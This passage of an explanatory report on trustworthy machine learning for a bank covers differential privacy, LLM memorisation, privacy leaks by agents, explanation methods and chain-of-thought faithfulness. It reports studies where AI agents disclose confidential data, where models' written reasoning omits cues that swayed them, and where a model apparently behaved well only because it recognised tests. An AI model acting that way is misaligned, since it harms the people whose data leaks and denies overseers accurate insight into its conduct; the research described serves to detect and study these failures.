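In other words, adding or removing one person's record can't make any result much more likely. The procedure must be randomized, and the probabilities refer to that randomness. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

In the pure form of the definition, where δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a person is in the data by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach odds of at most e^ε to 1, or a probability of e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). The table gives these upper limits, which hold even if the attacker already knows every other record.

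| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, differential privacy allows an attacker to become nearly certain whether a person's record was in the training data. Real attackers usually fall far short of this limit, so training at ε = 8 may still protect people in practice, but that protection is not mathematically guaranteed.

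The δ term allows a small chance that the limit fails, and δ needs to be tiny. Suppose the bank had 10,000 loan records and published one at random. That procedure would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, even though it would expose one borrower's record.

### Private training, step by step

The usual method is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD), which changes ordinary training to limit how much any single record can affect the parameters.

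1. Choose a random batch of records and compute the *gradient* of each one separately. The gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, that record pushes each parameter.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit *C*, shrink it to length *C*.
3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to the average, in proportion to *C*.
5. Adjust the parameters, and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total. Stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε and δ, known as the *privacy budget*.

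For a batch of *B* records with gradients *g*ᵢ, one step is

θ_new = θ − λ × [ (1/*B*) Σ clip(*g*ᵢ) + (σ*C*/*B*) × ξ ]

where θ stands for the parameters, λ for the step size, σ for the noise level and ξ for random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose *C* and σ are both 1 and the batch has 1,000 borrowers. However unusual her record, one borrower can move the average by at most 0.001, which is about the size of the noise in each parameter. A pattern that 500 borrowers share can move it by up to 0.5, so the model can still learn it. (Clipping weakens unusual records most, which can hurt small groups.)

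However, the noise goes into every parameter. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 1, which is also the maximum length of the average gradient. A batch ten times larger would cut the noise to a tenth, so private training needs very large batches and a lot of computation.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't prevent inferences about a person that could be made without her record in the training data. If the classifier learns that people with several unpaid credit-card bills often default, a lender can apply that rule to a woman who has never dealt with the bank. Strobel and Shokri treat such general patterns as what machine learning is supposed to reveal, and count as a privacy violation only what an attacker learns about individuals beyond those patterns. The woman may still object to how the lender uses the pattern, but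 adding noise during training won't resolve that objection.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. A customer with four loans has four records, so if the bank protects each loan at ε = 1, her limit is ε = 4, and an attacker who starts at even odds could reach 98% certainty. The bank would do better to set the limit per customer rather than per loan. Neither approach protects the data if a thief copies the loan file itself.

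### What language models memorise

The bank's assistant can leak training data in the same way, because an LLM also fits its training examples more closely than other text. DP-SGD works as a defence here too. The leak is easier to see in an LLM because it can write out what it has memorised.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's parameters store a text in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces it. Researchers usually measure memorisation through extraction, by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues word for word. The field treats 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the minimum for a convincing match, because shorter matches may be coincidence. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that a text was not memorised, since post-training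 often stops a chat model from reciting text that its parameters still hold.

Cooper reports that both open and commercial LLMs have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text, though the memorised text may be a small share of their training data. In earlier work, Cooper and co-authors extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024.

Cooper disputes a broader claim in another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, that further training could make models reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The paper counted every run of five matching words across 100 attempts at each excerpt, using prompts that summarised the excerpt in detail. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could match by chance. Cooper accepts that some matches, which ran to hundreds of words, are genuine. Without control experiments, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is genuine.

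A model can output text that exactly matches its training data without having memorised it. For example, a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" may have done the arithmetic. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore count as memorisation only the information a model holds about its particular training data, beyond general patterns. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns, and found that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter.

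If that figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. This is about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens, so the model can't have memorised most of its training data. But 3.6 gigabytes can hold the text of thousands of books. A customer's privacy depends on whether the model memorised her letter, which is more likely if the text is repeated in the training data.

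### The dispute over membership inference on LLMs

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. For most kinds of text the AUC was below 0.6, barely better than guessing. They give two reasons. Developers train LLMs on huge collections and use most of the text only about once, so each document has little effect on the model. The line between text inside and outside the training data is also blurry, since about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

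Earlier studies had reported much better results, but many had compared older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, so an attack could succeed by recognising a text's date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that on such benchmarks, "blind" methods that do not use the model at all can far outperform the published attacks.

One possible objection is that Duan and colleagues used weak attacks. The strongest attacks compare the target with many reference models trained with and without the record, which takes a great deal of compute for an LLM. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack clearly beat guessing, but under typical training conditions its AUC stayed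 between about 0.55 and 0.70. Repeating the training data made it much more effective. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

The most careful recent test, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The researchers matched members and non-members on wording and, where they could, on quality and date. To check the match, they used a classifier given only the texts, and it did no better than guessing. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text, and a model with 32 billion parameters was hardly more exposed than one with 13 billion.

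Duan and colleagues seem to be right about a typical web page, but that doesn't show that LLMs are private. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a text and whether they could extract it, so a supplier that reports only a failed membership test has not shown that its model won't reproduce someone's letter. The bank's own *fine-tuning*, meaning further training on its own data, is a greater concern, because training several times on the same 10,000 customer letters is much closer to training a classifier than to a single pass over web text.

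### VaultGemma and the cost of private training

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter LLM that it called the largest open model fully pre-trained with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in 9 billion. Each training update used roughly 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In the report's tests on about a million training passages, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some.

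This made the model much less capable. The table gives its percentage scores on tests of school science (ARC-Easy), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, from 2019 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

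Google puts the lag at roughly five years. Some of the gap comes from the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe that VaultGemma uses, rather than from privacy. But one would expect private training to hurt general knowledge most, because many facts appear in only a few documents.

The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that the model has in effect not learned a fact that appears in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many, so a phone number on fifty web pages gets little protection. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

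Private training may make a model invent facts as well as miss them. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and checked each claim. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure was 32.9% with no fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. The noise added in private training seems to flatten the model's predictions, moving probability from the right word to wrong ones.

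An ε of 16 guarantees almost nothing in the worst case, but private training at that level may still be worthwhile if real attacks are much weaker than the worst case. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on clinical notes and measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. After ordinary fine-tuning, perplexity differed between notes in the training data and notes outside it. After private fine-tuning at ε values up to 6.4, the perplexities were about 27 to 33 and the difference was at most 0.1.

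No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared. Google's more recent work, which Sinha presented in June in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), concerns private fine-tuning. That would protect the bank's customer letters but not anything the base model had already memorised, so a supplier that advertises a "privately tuned" assistant should say which data the tuning protects.

### Disclosure in use

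The assistant can also reveal facts that were not in its training data. To answer a question about a loan, it may read the customer's file, her earlier messages and notes from staff. If it then writes to her employer to confirm her salary, it has to leave out her missed payments.

The classifier doesn't have this problem because it returns a score and the bank's software decides who sees it, whereas the assistant chooses which facts to put into each message. Differential privacy doesn't help here because it makes each record nearly irrelevant to the output. An assistant that worked this way would protect privacy, but it would be useless because it would give every customer nearly the same answer regardless of what was in their file.

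Researchers usually analyse these cases with *contextual integrity*, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect to reach a bank loan officer. The information is the same in both cases, so a list of "sensitive" facts cannot determine whether sharing it violates privacy.

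Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, turned the theory into a test called ConfAIde, with four tiers:

1. The model rates how sensitive people would find a type of information, such as health records.
2. It judges whether a particular use of the information meets people's expectations.
3. It writes a reply for a character who knows a friend's secret and has a good reason to reveal it to someone else.
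4. It summarises a meeting for everyone who attended. Early on, three people discussed a secret about a colleague, who joined later. The summary has to omit the secret but include a fact that everyone needs, such as a deadline.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.8 in the first tier but only 0.1 in the third. In the fourth tier, GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although both were instructed to protect privacy. That tier had only 20 meetings, and both models are long out of date, but the gap between judging and acting has lasted. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes models as disclosing private information even when they show that they understand the boundary.

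Newer tests use *agents*, LLMs that carry out tasks with software such as email and calendars. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks. In one, a recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and the agent passed a confidential background check to the hiring manager. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, leaked information in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 94.4%. All 12 completed at least 93% of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not show that an agent would protect private information. The surrounding software also affected the leak rate, which rose to 43.6% when Claude Opus 5 ran in a different framework.

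The bank should expect much lower rates in ordinary work, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to tempt agents into saying too much and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The differences between kinds of information are more instructive, with agents leaking on average 17% of credit-card details but 85% of personal preferences. They seem to recognise facts that look secret, which is roughly ConfAIde's first tier, but do much worse with facts that are inappropriate to share only because of the context.

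The tests may misapply the theory of contextual integrity. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, reviewed nine earlier works, including ConfAIde, and found that only one judged whether information flows were appropriate. The others measured leaks of sensitive facts, sharing beyond what a task needed, or breaches of law. Law and social norms can differ. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. *AgentCIScope* is open to part of the same criticism because it draws its secrets from a fixed list and checks them against privacy laws, though it specifies who may not receive each one.

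A test that counts only leaks also gives a good score to an assistant that shares nothing. In *CI-Work* (2026), which covers workplace tasks, models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to disclose more that they should have withheld. As with over-refusal, the bank should also count the times its assistant withholds something the fraud team needs.

Letting the assistant open only the current customer's file would prevent many leaks, but one file can contain facts about several people. For example, a bank might refuse a borrower a larger loan because her brother, who guaranteed her existing one, has since gone bankrupt. If she asks the assistant why she was refused, the true answer is in her file but would disclose her brother's bankruptcy, so the bank has to decide beforehand how much the assistant may tell her.

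## Explainability

A borrower who is refused a larger loan may want to know why, so that she can correct an error in her file or qualify next year. The loan officer needs reasons too, because she has to decide whether to act on the classifier's flag. The bank can either use a model simple enough for people to read or add a method that explains a more complex one. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that researchers traditionally call a readable model *interpretable* and reserve *explainability* for the added methods, though many use the words interchangeably.

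A scorecard is one kind of readable model. Suppose it gives 2 points for each recent missed payment, 3 if debts exceed half of annual income, and 1 for less than a year in the current job. It flags anyone with 5 or more points. An applicant with two missed payments and a new job has 5 points. The officer can see why the scorecard flagged her, and that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. Nobody can follow a decision this way if the classifier averages a thousand decision trees.

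### Explaining one prediction with LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which uses a simple model to approximate a complicated one near a single case. Suppose the bank's message classifier labels "You charged me twice and nobody answers the phone" as a complaint. LIME explains the label in five steps.

1. Break the message into parts that people recognise, here its words.
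2. Make several thousand variants by deleting words at random.
3. Run the classifier on each variant and record the probability it gives to "complaint".
4. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the more it differs from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few words that predicts the recorded probabilities, counting errors on the closest variants most.

The last step chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

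Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability for variant *z* and π(*z*) is the variant's weight. The explanation is the list of words in *g* with their coefficients, such as 0.30 for "charged" and 0.25 for "twice". LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the explanation method LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On new web pages about religion, its accuracy was only 57%. A second version, trained without many of these words, was less accurate on the held-out posts (89%) but more accurate on the web pages (69%). Most people who saw the explanations chose the second version, although the first had scored higher on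 the held-out posts.

LIME's weighted sum can't express that "charged" and "twice" matter mainly as a pair. The explanation also depends on which variants of the message LIME happens to draw, so two runs on the same message may rank the words differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds that this sampling is one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME.

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. The same calculation can divide a prediction among the facts it is based on. Suppose a model predicts a 0.10 risk of default with no information about an applicant, 0.20 knowing her income, 0.30 knowing her debt and 0.50 knowing both. Income adds 0.10 to the predicted risk if the debt is unknown and 0.20 if it is known, so the method averages the two and attributes 0.15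 to income.

| | Income first | Debt first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to income | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Credit to debt | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The two credits add up to 0.40, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.50. With *n* facts, the credit for fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts, |*S*| is the number of facts in the set, and *v* is the prediction from the facts in a set. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

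Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP, a widely used method, on this idea. They proved that, among explanations that add up one credit per fact, only SHAP's has three properties. The credits sum to the prediction, a missing fact gets no credit, and a fact's credit never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes more.

Twenty facts form about a million sets, so programs usually approximate SHAP values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that SHAP's general-purpose approximation assumes the facts are independent. To leave out an applicant's debt, the program typically fills in debts from other people's files. The classifier may then score someone who earns £15,000 and owes £900,000. Its training data included no such person, so its score for her means little.

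### Tests that added explanations failed

An explanation can look sensible and still have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. One test replaces the model's parameters, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. Another trains a model on shuffled labels. Both changes should alter the highlighting. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, did not depend on the parameters or the training data. Their maps could not help anyone find a fault in the model.

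*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images used. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each model, and its maps looked different for a random model. When an image contains only one object, a method that traces outlines may highlight the same pixels whatever the model has learned. The original failure is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it first seemed, though a convincing map is still poor evidence that a method works.

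*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that leading explanation methods often gave different explanations of the same prediction, and that practitioners chose between them by ad hoc rules. Suppose the loan file records both monthly and annual income, and the classifier uses only the annual figure. A Shapley calculation that fills in each figure independently gives all the credit to annual income. One that accounts for the link between the two figures splits the credit equally, because either can be worked out from the other. Both explanations are defensible, since the first shows which inputs the classifier uses and the second shows which inputs carry the information its prediction depends on. A borrower who receives only one of them won't know which kind it is.

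The most general criticism is a proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024). It covers methods, including SHAP, that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its credits sum to the gap between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if its credits for the sum of two models equal the sum of its credits for each. The proof shows that for reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, a user of these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

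The credit an explanation assigns to a feature may not show how changing that feature would affect the score. For example, if a model uses only income, its average score is 0.10 and an applicant scores 0.20, completeness requires the credit for income to be 0.10. The credit is the same whether earning £1,000 more would raise or lower her score. If the model multiplies income by a fixed number, she can work out the direction from the credit and the average income, but in a flexible model the score may either rise or fall as income increases from her level.

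Some Shapley values may still be useful, since the proof shows only that such methods *can* fail. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it. If the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, the bank can raise the income in her file and run the classifier again.

### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would have the bank use an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation added to a black box must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, the loan officer can't tell whether a given application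 is among the other 10%.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on data with meaningful columns, such as loan records. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. She reasons that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

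Lundberg and Lee start from the opposite premise, that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data. Much of the advantage of complex models comes from images and text, and nobody has built a readable model that could do the assistant's job.

Even on tabular data, a small loss of accuracy may matter to a large lender. Suppose a scorecard caught 580 of the 1,000 defaulters instead of 600, with the same 600 false alarms. Accuracy would fall only from 90% to 89.8%, but if a default costs five times as much as a lost customer, the cost of errors would rise from 2,600 to 2,700 units. Many banks would accept that in return for exact reasons for every decision. Ferrario and Loi doubt that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is any easier to understand than other models,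 and Rudin accepts that good readable models take more work to build. For loan decisions, her advice still seems right as a default, because the bank can build both models and measure the difference.

### What a language model writes about its reasoning

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and anyone can ask for reasons afterwards. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition: an explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction. Written reasoning can be unfaithful because it includes reasons that played no part in the prediction or leaves out ones that did.

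In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning leaves out factors that influenced their answers. They planted cues in the prompt, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' reasoning hardly ever mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (2026) credits this work with establishing the method of planting a cue and checking whether the model reports it.

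Those models had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models that did. It compared their answers to each question with and without a hint, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For many kinds of hint the rate was below 20%, which is the figure *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives.

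Other studies summarised in *Lie to Me* found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though one of those studies used only one kind of hint. Everything a model writes can be accurate and still leave out a key factor, so researchers now separately measure how well someone could monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

The written reasoning may still affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut it short or removed steps to see whether the answer changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead inserts errors and checks whether the rest of the reasoning follows them. It finds that the effect depends on task difficulty. This is plausible, since a model that can answer an easy question at once does not need to write down steps, but on a long calculation it may have nowhere else to keep the intermediate results.

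Suppose a loan officer asks an AI assistant to review an application and adds, "I think this one's a no." The assistant recommends rejection and cites the applicant's short employment history. The history may really be short, but the assistant may have recommended rejection because of the officer's remark. The officer can check by asking again without the remark in a new conversation, ideally several times, since replies vary even when the prompt is the same.

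### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the model. As an LLM processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers, called *features*, correspond to concepts. This work has revived a fading interest in explanation. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) counted nine papers on explainability at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in 2021 and 2022 combined, two in 2025 and 13 in 2026.

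Researchers can run experiments on a model's internal activity that they can't run on its written reasoning. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to features for harm and refusal, which together stopped the model from drawing on the correct option. Weakening one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This shows that the feature was a cause of the fall, but the model was small and the questions were far simpler than most customers' questions.

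Researchers have also used interpretability to expose a misleading safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern for that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Other tools turn activations into words. The J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, estimates how activity in a middle layer would affect the model's output, and uses this to list the concepts the model is representing at that point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues,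 2026) uses a related technique to detect where a model's written reasoning differs from its internal reasoning.

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to break models down into understandable parts and describe completely how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to produce benefits within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Lindsey reports that a complete description has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

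Explainability is urgent partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a less useful way to understand them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, citing one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in early designs and tools, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in one improved image model's last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Datasets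 Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) finds the evidence impressive but cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' models. Labelling neurons is also not enough to explain a reply, which requires tracing how a great many of them interact.

The bank can use little of this directly. If it rents its assistant from a supplier, it sees the output text but not the activations, so it has to rely on the supplier's monitoring.

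### What explanations do for trust

Developers often add explanations hoping that people will trust the system more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly of systems other than LLMs. They found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. This correlation is weak by the paper's own scale, although they call it "moderate" in the abstract. Results also varied between studies more than chance would explain, and the reported spread suggests a true correlation close to zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others.

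Other things can matter more to users than explanations. Atf and Lewis cite a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers had built it rather than a company.

A higher correlation would not necessarily be better. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with the important parts of each picture highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who suggested that it was using the snow rose from 12 to 25. The explanations were useful because they reduced trust in a bad classifier. Atf and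 Lewis quote Rudin and co-authors making the same point about readable models, which simply "allow users to discern whether to trust them."

Explanations can also lead people to accept an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Readable models don't necessarily prevent this. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

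Suppose the bank's officers review 100 flags, of which 50 are correct. Without explanations, they accept 40 of the correct flags and 25 of the wrong ones, so they decide 65 cases correctly (40 acceptances and 25 rejections). With explanations, they accept 47 of the correct flags and 40 of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate rises from 65% to 87%, which a supplier could present as a gain in trust, but the number of correct decisions falls from 65 to 57. The extra trust isn't warranted, because it doesn't depend on whether the flag is right.

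Ferrario and Loi argue that trusting a system means relying on it with little monitoring. On their account, explanations foster trust only if they justify believing that the system is trustworthy, and this belief leads people to monitor it less. They doubt that explanations do this for the person using the system, and suggest that the public may benefit instead. For example, a patient can reasonably trust a doctor and an AI together if the doctor uses the explanations to catch the AI's errors, which the doctor can do only without trusting the AI completely.

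Explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes most when they make its answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. They followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze themselves. For example, a loan officer can do little with being told that income contributed 0.15 to a score. If the screen also shows that the classifier used an income of £2,400 a year, she can see at once that the branch entered a monthly figure.

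## How the facets conflict and support each other in classical models

An explanation that helps a loan officer catch a mistake can also help an outsider work out whose records were in the classifier's training data. Cresswell surveyed research on five facets (fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness, explainability and uncertainty) and reports that, in all ten pairs, improving either facet can harm the other. The table gives an example of each effect, all from Cresswell's survey except the effect of fairness on explainability, which comes from *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021). *Coverage* means the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer.

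| X and Y | How work on X can harm Y | How work on Y can harm X |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and privacy | Correcting for a group means collecting its members' sensitive details | Private training costs small groups more accuracy |
| Fairness and robustness | Extra weight on a small group can make its cases easier to attack | Adversarial training widens accuracy gaps |
| Fairness and explainability | Reweighting the data makes explanations of some models less faithful | Explanations may be less faithful for some groups, or hide a bias |
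| Fairness and uncertainty | Equal coverage needs larger prediction sets | People gain least from the sets for groups whose sets are large |
| Privacy and robustness | Private training can make a model easier to fool | Adversarial training exposes training records |
| Privacy and explainability | Noise makes explanations less faithful | Explanations give attackers more information |
| Privacy and uncertainty | Noise makes prediction sets larger | Prediction sets give attackers more information |
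| Robustness and explainability | Outside images, robust models can be harder to explain | Tiny input changes can alter an explanation but not the prediction |
| Robustness and uncertainty | Adversarial training makes prediction sets larger | Attackers can break the assumption behind the coverage guarantee |
| Explainability and uncertainty | Explaining a doubtful prediction can make it look certain | A set of answers is harder to explain than one answer |

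### Private training and small groups

Private training with DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and then adds noise. Suppose one borrower's record has a gradient of length 4 and another's has a gradient of length 0.8. The first borrower is unlike most others, and the model still predicts her badly. In ordinary training, her record contributes five times as much to the parameter update as the other borrower's, which is how the model learns about people like her. With a clipping limit of 1, her gradient shrinks to 1 while the other stays at 0.8, so her record contributes only 1.25 times as much.

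Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured how differential privacy affects accuracy on handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data to 500, against about 6,000 of each other digit. After ordinary training, a network recognised 97% of new 8s and 99% of new 2s. After differentially private training with ε of about 6, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

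It took both clipping and noise to cause this. The network still recognised 93% of the 8s with clipping but no noise, and the same share with noise but no clipping. An unclipped gradient is large enough to stand out from the noise, and the model can still learn from a clipped one if there is no noise to hide it. With both, the two or three 8s in each batch had gradients no larger than the noise, so the model learned little from them.

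Private training doesn't always reduce accuracy more for a small group. In another of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, reptiles were relatively rare among the training photographs, but the private model classified them well. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that the minority did not always lose more accuracy on Adult and Dutch, two datasets about people. The loss also depends on the model and on how complicated each group's data are. Loan records are more like Adult and Dutch than like handwritten digits, so the bank should measure the loss in groups A and B rather than assume it.

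If group B does lose more, the usual remedies interfere with privacy. Developers often copy a small group's records or give them extra weight, but the privacy guarantee assumes that each record contributes one clipped gradient. Four copies of a borrower's record would weaken her protection as much as having four loans does. Larger batches narrowed the gap in the digit experiment, but they also raised ε.

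### Proofs that fairness and privacy conflict

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) report in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates, even when the training procedure has access to the whole population. They also describe a private procedure that is approximately fair with high probability.

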